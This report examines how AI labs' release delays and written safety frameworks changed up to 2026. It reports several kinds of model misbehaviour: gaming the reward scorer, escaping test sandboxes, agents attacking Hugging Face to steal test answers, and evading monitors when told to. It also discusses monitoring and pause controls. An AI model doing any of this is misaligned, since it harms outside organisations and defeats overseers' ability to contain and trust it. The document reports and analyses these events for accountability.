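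The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was more hurried. It was the first major trial of OpenAI's new safety framework, a published policy that sets out safeguards for different levels of capability. Staff squeezed the framework's tests into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough but was "not the best way to do it". The company had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied cutting corners and said OpenAI had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work.

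GPT-4o received more than a week of testing. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers had access to successive versions of the model from early March until late June, so some of this work took place after the launch. The report is dated 8 August, almost three months after the launch, whereas OpenAI had published GPT-4's report on launch day.

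Computing power is another measure of a lab's priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to study how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company never kept this promise, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team before the four years were up. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

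In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week to check its reasoning model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, which draws on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. One tester said the company had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. Another, who had worked on GPT-4, said testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

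The table shows how long companies waited to release a finished model, where the dates are known.

| Model | Finished | Released | Interval | Caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | By 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | Almost 9 months | Counted from the announcement to the free download |
| First Claude | Spring or summer 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 to 12 months | Anthropic wanted to avoid a race and used the model for research |
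| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Includes work on usefulness, and Bing had a version in February |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 13 May 2024 | Unknown | One week for the framework's tests, but outside testing began in March |
| o3 | Not published | 16 April 2025 | Unknown | Less than a week for some testers, but OpenAI had shown an early version in December 2024 |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show that the interval shrank from nine months to one week. The long intervals cover everything a company did between finishing a model and releasing it, while the week is the time some testers had for specific tests. The releases also differed in how easily a company could reverse them. OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4 after launch, but it could not recall copies of GPT-2.

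The Financial Times comparison is fairer because it compares how long testers had with each model. But it still sets GPT-4's testers as a group against the o3 testers who had the least time. Testing time at OpenAI almost certainly fell, though probably by less than the headline figures suggest. There are no equally detailed reports about other companies, so testing time may not have fallen there.

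### Do faster releases mean less care?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness. Automation could save a lot of time on questions testers already know how to ask. It helps less with finding capabilities nobody expected, such as those people discovered in GPT-4 after two months.

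Some of the reported changes concerned which models OpenAI tested and how thoroughly, rather than speed. The company had said it would fine-tune models, for example on virology, to find out how dangerous a determined user could make them. People familiar with the testing said it had done this only to a limited extent, with an older, weaker model. OpenAI also ran some safety tests on versions that it updated before release, though it said the tested versions were "basically identical" to the final ones.

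OpenAI's broader defence is that releasing models gradually makes them safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AGI will arrive through a series of steadily more useful systems, so each release teaches developers how to make the next one safe. OpenAI had some evidence for this, because people misused GPT-3 in different ways from those it had feared most. The same post describes OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that came from expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

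Miles Brundage, who helped plan GPT-2's release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected that account. He said that nobody had based the release decision on a sudden jump, and that the staged release was an early example of gradual deployment. Brundage thought OpenAI was starting to treat worries as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

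Brundage is right that GPT-2's harmlessness does not show that the caution was a mistake. OpenAI didn't know in February 2019 how people would use the model, and waiting nine months did it little harm. Robert Trager, whose models of technology races appeared earlier, saw a different weakness in OpenAI's case for gradual release. He told Nolan that it works best when each version differs only slightly from the last, and doubted that this would be true of OpenAI's systems. Learning from use also works only if the first serious misuse is survivable, which is reasonable to assume for spam but not for a biological weapon.

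### Caution about harmless models and dangerous ones

The models that companies held back longest turned out to be unable to cause a catastrophe, so the long delays mainly gave companies practice. GPT-2 could not reliably stay coherent beyond a few paragraphs. GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at finding and exploiting security flaws, and OpenAI found in tests that it added no significant risk of biological attack.

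OpenAI continued to use outside testers, publish safety reports and keep its most capable models on its own computers. But testers had less time with o3 than with GPT-4, even though o3 was much closer to being dangerous.

In June 2025, two months after releasing o3, OpenAI said it expected some of the model's successors to reach the "high" risk level for biology in its safety framework. At that level, a model might help people with little scientific training make known biological weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was increasing its safety testing in response.

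OpenAI may therefore have become less careful about releases in general while paying more attention to one danger. That could be a sensible use of limited time, since months spent checking for spam would do little to prevent a pandemic. But OpenAI would still need to know how close each model was to posing that danger. As of April 2025, it had not reported how o1 or o3-mini, the reasoning models it released before o3, would perform after the kind of virology training a determined attacker might give them.

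## What happened to the AI labs' written promises to stop as the thresholds came near?

Until 2023, AI companies mostly decided model by model how long to hold back a release. Then three of them published safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

In these frameworks, the companies made if-then commitments to add specific safeguards when tests found a dangerous capability. Each company also had to decide what to do if a model was ready before the safeguards were, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to stop.

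### What Anthropic and OpenAI first promised

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required more protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy. One trigger for stricter safeguards was a model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

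Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such capable models would require. It had therefore promised to pause if it lacked safeguards that it had not yet described.

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the remaining risk was high or lower. If the risk was still critical, OpenAI would have to stop developing the model until better safeguards reduced the risk. The table gives the main triggers in simplified form.

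| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attacks well-protected systems without human help, given a detailed plan | Devises and carries out new attacks on such systems, given only a goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with basic training to create a threat | Helps anyone to create a known threat, or an expert to create a highly dangerous new one |
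| Persuasion | Matches a person who can change opinion across a country | Persuades almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Autonomy | Completes new AI research tasks that would be a significant step towards improving itself | Does AI research entirely on its own, or survives and copies itself outside the company's control |

OpenAI wrote that as its systems came closer to AGI, it was "becoming even more careful about the development of our models". It also called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. Anthropic (2026) described Google DeepMind's framework as broadly similar to its own.

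The labs' promises to stop required little sacrifice in 2023, when Anthropic's models were essentially chatbots. The companies also set the thresholds, ran the tests and could rewrite the policies, so the promises would be hard to enforce if keeping them later required a large sacrifice.

### Anthropic's early revisions and the first activation of ASL-3

Anthropic first revised its policy in October 2024. The revision retained the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of the details. For example, the original policy required stricter safeguards (ASL-3) for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic decided that the early form of this ability did not need them, so reaching it would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation. The revision also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up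 AI research.

In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admitted to a few small breaches in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic said nobody could yet measure that margin with confidence.

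Anthropic judged that these breaches created minimal risk, which is probably right. It then relaxed some of the rules it had broken, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin. This looks a little like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. But Anthropic disclosed its breaches voluntarily and gave technical reasons for the changes, such as wanting staff to run fewer but better tests.

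A more serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic's models were approaching the biological weapons threshold. The company could not tell whether they had crossed it, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. They were mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons.

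Anthropic's response is the best evidence from the frameworks that caution can grow as a danger approaches. The company acted before it was sure of the danger, and its written policy gave staff a reason to have the safeguards ready. But Anthropic described the costs as reasonable, and because the safeguards were ready, it did not have to pause.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month, so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a state. The company argued that amateurs seeking a weapon were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic had a stronger incentive to accept it once the standard was about to apply.

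### How OpenAI allowed for careless rivals

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. It had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

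The change for high-risk models was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a very capable model if its safeguards brought the risk down to medium. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had strengthened the requirements for sufficiently reducing risks.

Still, OpenAI had made the change at a convenient time. By June it expected some of o3's successors to reach the high level for biology, so the old limit would soon have mattered.

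The exception for rivals was a bigger change, because it let the least careful company influence what OpenAI would release. The exception has some logic, since withholding a dangerous model prevents less harm if a similar one is already public, as with GPT-2 by late 2019. But a second dangerous model could still do harm if it were cheaper, easier to use or slightly more capable. Companies could also disagree about whether two models were similar.

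OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it was not the kind of severe harm it was meant to cover. It planned to address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because OpenAI's 2023 definition of critical persuasion described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests.

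Another critic, ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version was clearly better than the old one but still "totally inadequate". In it, OpenAI paid more attention to misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) in models used inside the company. But OpenAI generally did not say how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the critic thought it had not committed to much.

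OpenAI was firmer about development. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at the critical level while the company is still developing it, even if there are no plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra in August 2026 to meet this requirement. OpenAI had not raised the threshold to avoid the requirement, and part of the definition of critical cyber capability it applied to Astra was word for word the same as in 2023.

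### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the strictest safeguards in its industry recommendations, which it said it could not promise to follow alone. It also narrowed its promises to delay models so that they apply in only two situations.

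| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
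| A rival is close behind or ahead and has weak safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation in which companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's promised caution now depends on its lead, as caution does in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Anthropic also acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

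The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. It covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and for now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. A model dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not trigger either promise to delay, although Anthropic committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections or better ones for such models.

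Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, after readers questioned the new wording, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, to make its models safer. This states an intention but does not commit the company to anything.

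The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons changed in May. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. The new definition is broader in that it includes disasters comparable to COVID-19. But the model must now be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, which is harder than significantly helping a team that has expert support.

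Anthropic found the threshold for automated AI research especially hard to define. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9).

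The doubling test would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that progress might then continue at a steady pace. That may be true, but AI could still be doing a large share of the research before either promise to delay applied. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

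### Anthropic's explanation of what failed

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had expected the original promises to push its own staff to build safeguards and other companies to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. It had thought that by the time models reached the highest levels, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could provide alone.

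Anthropic's policy helped it build better safeguards, and other companies published frameworks, but the thresholds did not create the agreement Anthropic had hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

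Written thresholds were supposed to provide the alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never come for AI. This partly worked inside Anthropic, which activated its ASL-3 safeguards despite being unsure they were required. But the company found that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth. It still thought effective government action was possible, but expected it to take a long time and saw no sign of it arising "organically" as models crossed thresholds. This criticism applied mainly to the US federal government, since California, New York and the European Union had all made rules for frontier AI companies. Even so, Anthropic had been among the companies most hopeful that outsiders would grow cautious as AI advanced, and it had concluded that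 they would not do so by themselves.

The highest safeguards were a separate problem, because a RAND report cited by Anthropic found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

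### Did Anthropic break its promise?

In a narrow sense, Anthropic did not break its written promise to pause, because it changed the policy before any model had required a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the promises were more binding.

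Critics can reasonably reply that a promise to stop is most useful when stopping becomes hard, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise just as it was losing confidence that its models were below a major threshold. The criticism continued in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

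Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is reasonable if rivals are close and would not slow down in response, because a pause might then delay Anthropic's models without delaying the danger. But anyone could have made it in 2023. Since then, Anthropic had found other companies and governments less willing to commit themselves than it had hoped, but it had not learned that the models were less dangerous than it had feared.

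Anthropic could also have weakened the promise less, for example by promising a pause of a few months or keeping an unconditional promise for biological weapons alone. A short pause would hurt the company's competitive position less and give rivals time to respond.

This also conflicts somewhat with the company's wider strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", because staff and customers who value its good practices press other companies to copy them. If that works for classifiers, it might also work for a pause. But a company gives up much less by copying a classifier than by stopping work, so Anthropic could consistently believe that rivals would copy its classifiers but not a pause.

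In the same essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. For now he wants laws that slow the whole field down, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a more detailed policy on the pace of development. Under these proposals no lab would have to stop alone, but they won't restrain any lab until governments or rivals agree.

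### What became stricter

Anthropic made some of its practices stricter while weakening its promise to pause. It has kept improving its classifiers since 2025, and some other companies now use similar ones against biological weapons. In October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its classifiers, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The system was meant to find at least as many weaknesses as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

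Since version 3.0, Anthropic has also had to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists ways its reassuring conclusions about misalignment could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and so behave better in them than elsewhere.

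Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review itself. In July, however, Anthropic stopped requiring that all its regular staff receive the full report and set a minimum of 200 instead.

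These measures make it easier for outsiders to notice if Anthropic takes a large risk. They don't require the company to stop, and the chief executive and another official still decide whether to go ahead. If Anthropic justifies a risk largely by pointing to its rivals, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

The frameworks also influenced the law. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules on AI. According to Anthropic, governments have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules. A company covered by such a law can still weaken its thresholds, but it can't legally abandon its framework.

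### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

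OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it wanted a broader framework to combine safeguards for training and release. It had already begun to require stronger evidence during training that models behaved as intended. OpenAI appears not to have published the framework by early December.

It is also unclear who will test OpenAI's models and forecast risks. The 2023 framework gave this job to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

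On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) reports that they want companies to have safeguards before each step. Like Amodei's plan, their proposal depends on other companies agreeing.

OpenAI's existing rule for critical models applies whether or not others agree. The company wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so when it decides whether to keep the rule, it will know much more about the expense and delay involved than it did in 2023.

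## What did AI labs do in 2026 when their models crossed the thresholds?

In 2026 AI models became good enough at hacking to test whether the labs would keep their promises. Anthropic withheld a model from the public because of this ability, and OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed the critical threshold in its framework. Both companies also found that their agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In response, they paused some of their training, usually for a few weeks.

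### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, but kept it from the public, partly because it was very good at getting past cybersecurity defences. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had made generally available.

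The public therefore waited about two months for a model at this level. Fable 5 was still highly capable, so Anthropic was relying on its safeguards, not on evidence that the danger was smaller than it had feared. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the launch. Some customers disliked the result. Anthropic had been quietly downgrading certain requests, but changed course within days when people objected. Mythos 5, which runs without the safeguards against cyberattacks, remained available only to selected partners and testers.

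Anthropic had a better case for holding back Mythos than OpenAI had for holding back GPT-2 in 2019, which critics suspected was a publicity stunt. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales, and no known accident had forced it to. Its framework doesn't appear to have required the delay either, since the February revision left only narrow promises to delay.

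### What Anthropic stopped in the spring

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company also slowed some of its internal work, much of it on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. In February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to trick the scoring system.

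By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them.

In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic said it made these changes because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers and the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences.

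This caution took substantial resources, and it came before Anthropic knew of any serious accident. Some of the work would have made business sense anyway, because a company wants to prevent the theft of its models and keep its services running. Anthropic also published its account after its accidents, when it had reason to show that it had been careful. The work had largely not covered the tests that outside companies ran on its models, where the accidents reported in July happened.

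Anthropic later looked for evidence that checking the training tasks had helped. It trained a model on 80 sets of tasks with known flaws, then put it through simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. This model attacked simulated outside systems to raise its score. None of the public models the company tested misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment suggests that the checks prevented worse behaviour, but the comparison is extreme because a normal training run would contain mostly sound tasks.

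Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment for tests, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It disclosed its role the next day.

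OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that only its staff could use. It first saw the attack as a security problem and later as misalignment, because the agents had resorted to forbidden methods when their tasks were hard.

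Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw in late May that models were escaping their sandbox and let the evaluation run. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If staff were reassured because nothing terrible seemed to follow, they behaved like the people in the near-miss experiments.

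OpenAI did act on at least one warning in 2026, when it stopped internal use of a different long-running model after seeing the model look for ways to act outside its sandbox. It later restored limited access under tighter controls, IT Brief reported.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a safer way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before it resumed. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while staff trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

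Automated systems at OpenAI now check what its models are doing and alert staff, who should stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious warning is false. OpenAI gave no figure for what it lost by pausing, but it estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. On a fixed budget, a lab would have about a sixth less computing power for the models themselves. Unlike the pause, this reduction lasts as long as the monitoring does.

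The new controls mostly covered models still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's public safeguards at the time would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI had been protecting the public more carefully from misuse by its customers than from its own experiments.

### Astra and the rule to halt

OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, which had played no part in the July attack. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and told the White House that it would delay the release.

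By 18 August many Astra jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. On 28 August it restarted the large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. It formally designated Astra as critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

Whether this complied with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on how one reads it. The framework required the company to "halt further development" of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards, but not until every safeguard was working. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and on 18 August it described security requirements that it had defined over the previous few weeks, so some development probably continued while it was still working out the standards.

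OpenAI could reply that the rule did not yet apply, because it had not established that Astra was critical. By the time it did, it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. But requiring a halt only after a formal designation gives a company a reason to delay the designation until its safeguards are ready. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and it was more cautious than it had to be in announcing the uncertain result.

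*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several critics who thought that the models behind the July attack already met the critical definition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and what safeguards it planned. OpenAI did not answer such questions directly, and later called Astra the first model it had placed at the critical level.

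One of the critics, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, conceded that the definition was vague. One way for a model to meet it is to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", which the July attack may not have shown. He had disputed OpenAI's wording before. In February the company had argued that a high-risk model did not need certain safeguards against misalignment because it could not work independently for long periods, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked for days.

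If those agents met the critical definition, OpenAI should have applied its rule to them in July. Otherwise, a model can escape a test and attack another company without reaching the level at which development must halt.

OpenAI had some evidence for loosening its restrictions on Astra. In tests modelled on the July incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

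OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was less useful than Sol's for catching bad behaviour. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that Astra was still less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But part of the case for release rested on monitoring, which had become less reliable as the model became more dangerous.

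### A second escape and a wider pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The incident was small compared with the July attack, but it happened about a month after OpenAI announced its improved controls. The company told Kahn and other reporters nothing until 25 September, when it published a report admitting that the escape had exposed a gap in those controls.

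OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at the company, wrote that it had stopped "all inference for our most capable models" (inference means running a trained model). In July, a far more serious attack had led to a longer but narrower pause in training. OpenAI therefore seems to have become more willing to stop when something goes wrong.

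OpenAI said it would restart after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. In these tests, teams of its own agents looked for ways out and found flaws it had not known about, which it then fixed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with no internet access, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that staff could also use the most advanced models again.

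OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed its internal systems and found other weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes when they published their findings in October. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

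### Anthropic's partial pauses and the other labs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems. The models had mistakenly been left connected to the internet in an outside testing environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Later that month Anthropic found another incident, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

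On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

But at the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work. It had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. If that suspension began soon after the incidents, it was probably under way when Anthropic was arguing that it did not need to pause. The suspension is compatible with that argument, which was about stopping work on whole models, not on particular tasks.

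Most of this work had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic had built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to leave its test environment and alerts staff. It also asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment was sealed. Some of the riskiest training tasks stayed on hold until someone could review them or an improved classifier was ready. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that both labs were slowing parts of their work but "neither is stopping".

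Less is known about Google and Meta. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have paused training or delayed a release publicly in response. They may have made changes in private, as Anthropic did for about a month. But a private pause does little to slow a race, because it can't reassure rivals who don't know about it.

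### Did thresholds or accidents cause the caution?

Dangerous capabilities may have led OpenAI and Anthropic to take precautions in 2026 that required sacrifices, as the frameworks were designed to ensure. Or the companies may have slowed down only briefly, and because of accidents. The table compares the main steps they took.

| What the company stopped | Main trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
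|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public access to Mythos-class models | Hacking ability | April to 9 June | Safeguards on the public version |
| Anthropic: changes to training tasks | Flaws outpacing its checks | About a month from April | Rebuilt system and new checks on each repaired task |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks from late July | Stronger containment and wider monitoring |
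| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning | Incidents reported on 30 July and 4 August | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Blocking classifier or human review |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Possible critical hacking ability | From 7 August, with no single end date | Each job had to meet the standard |
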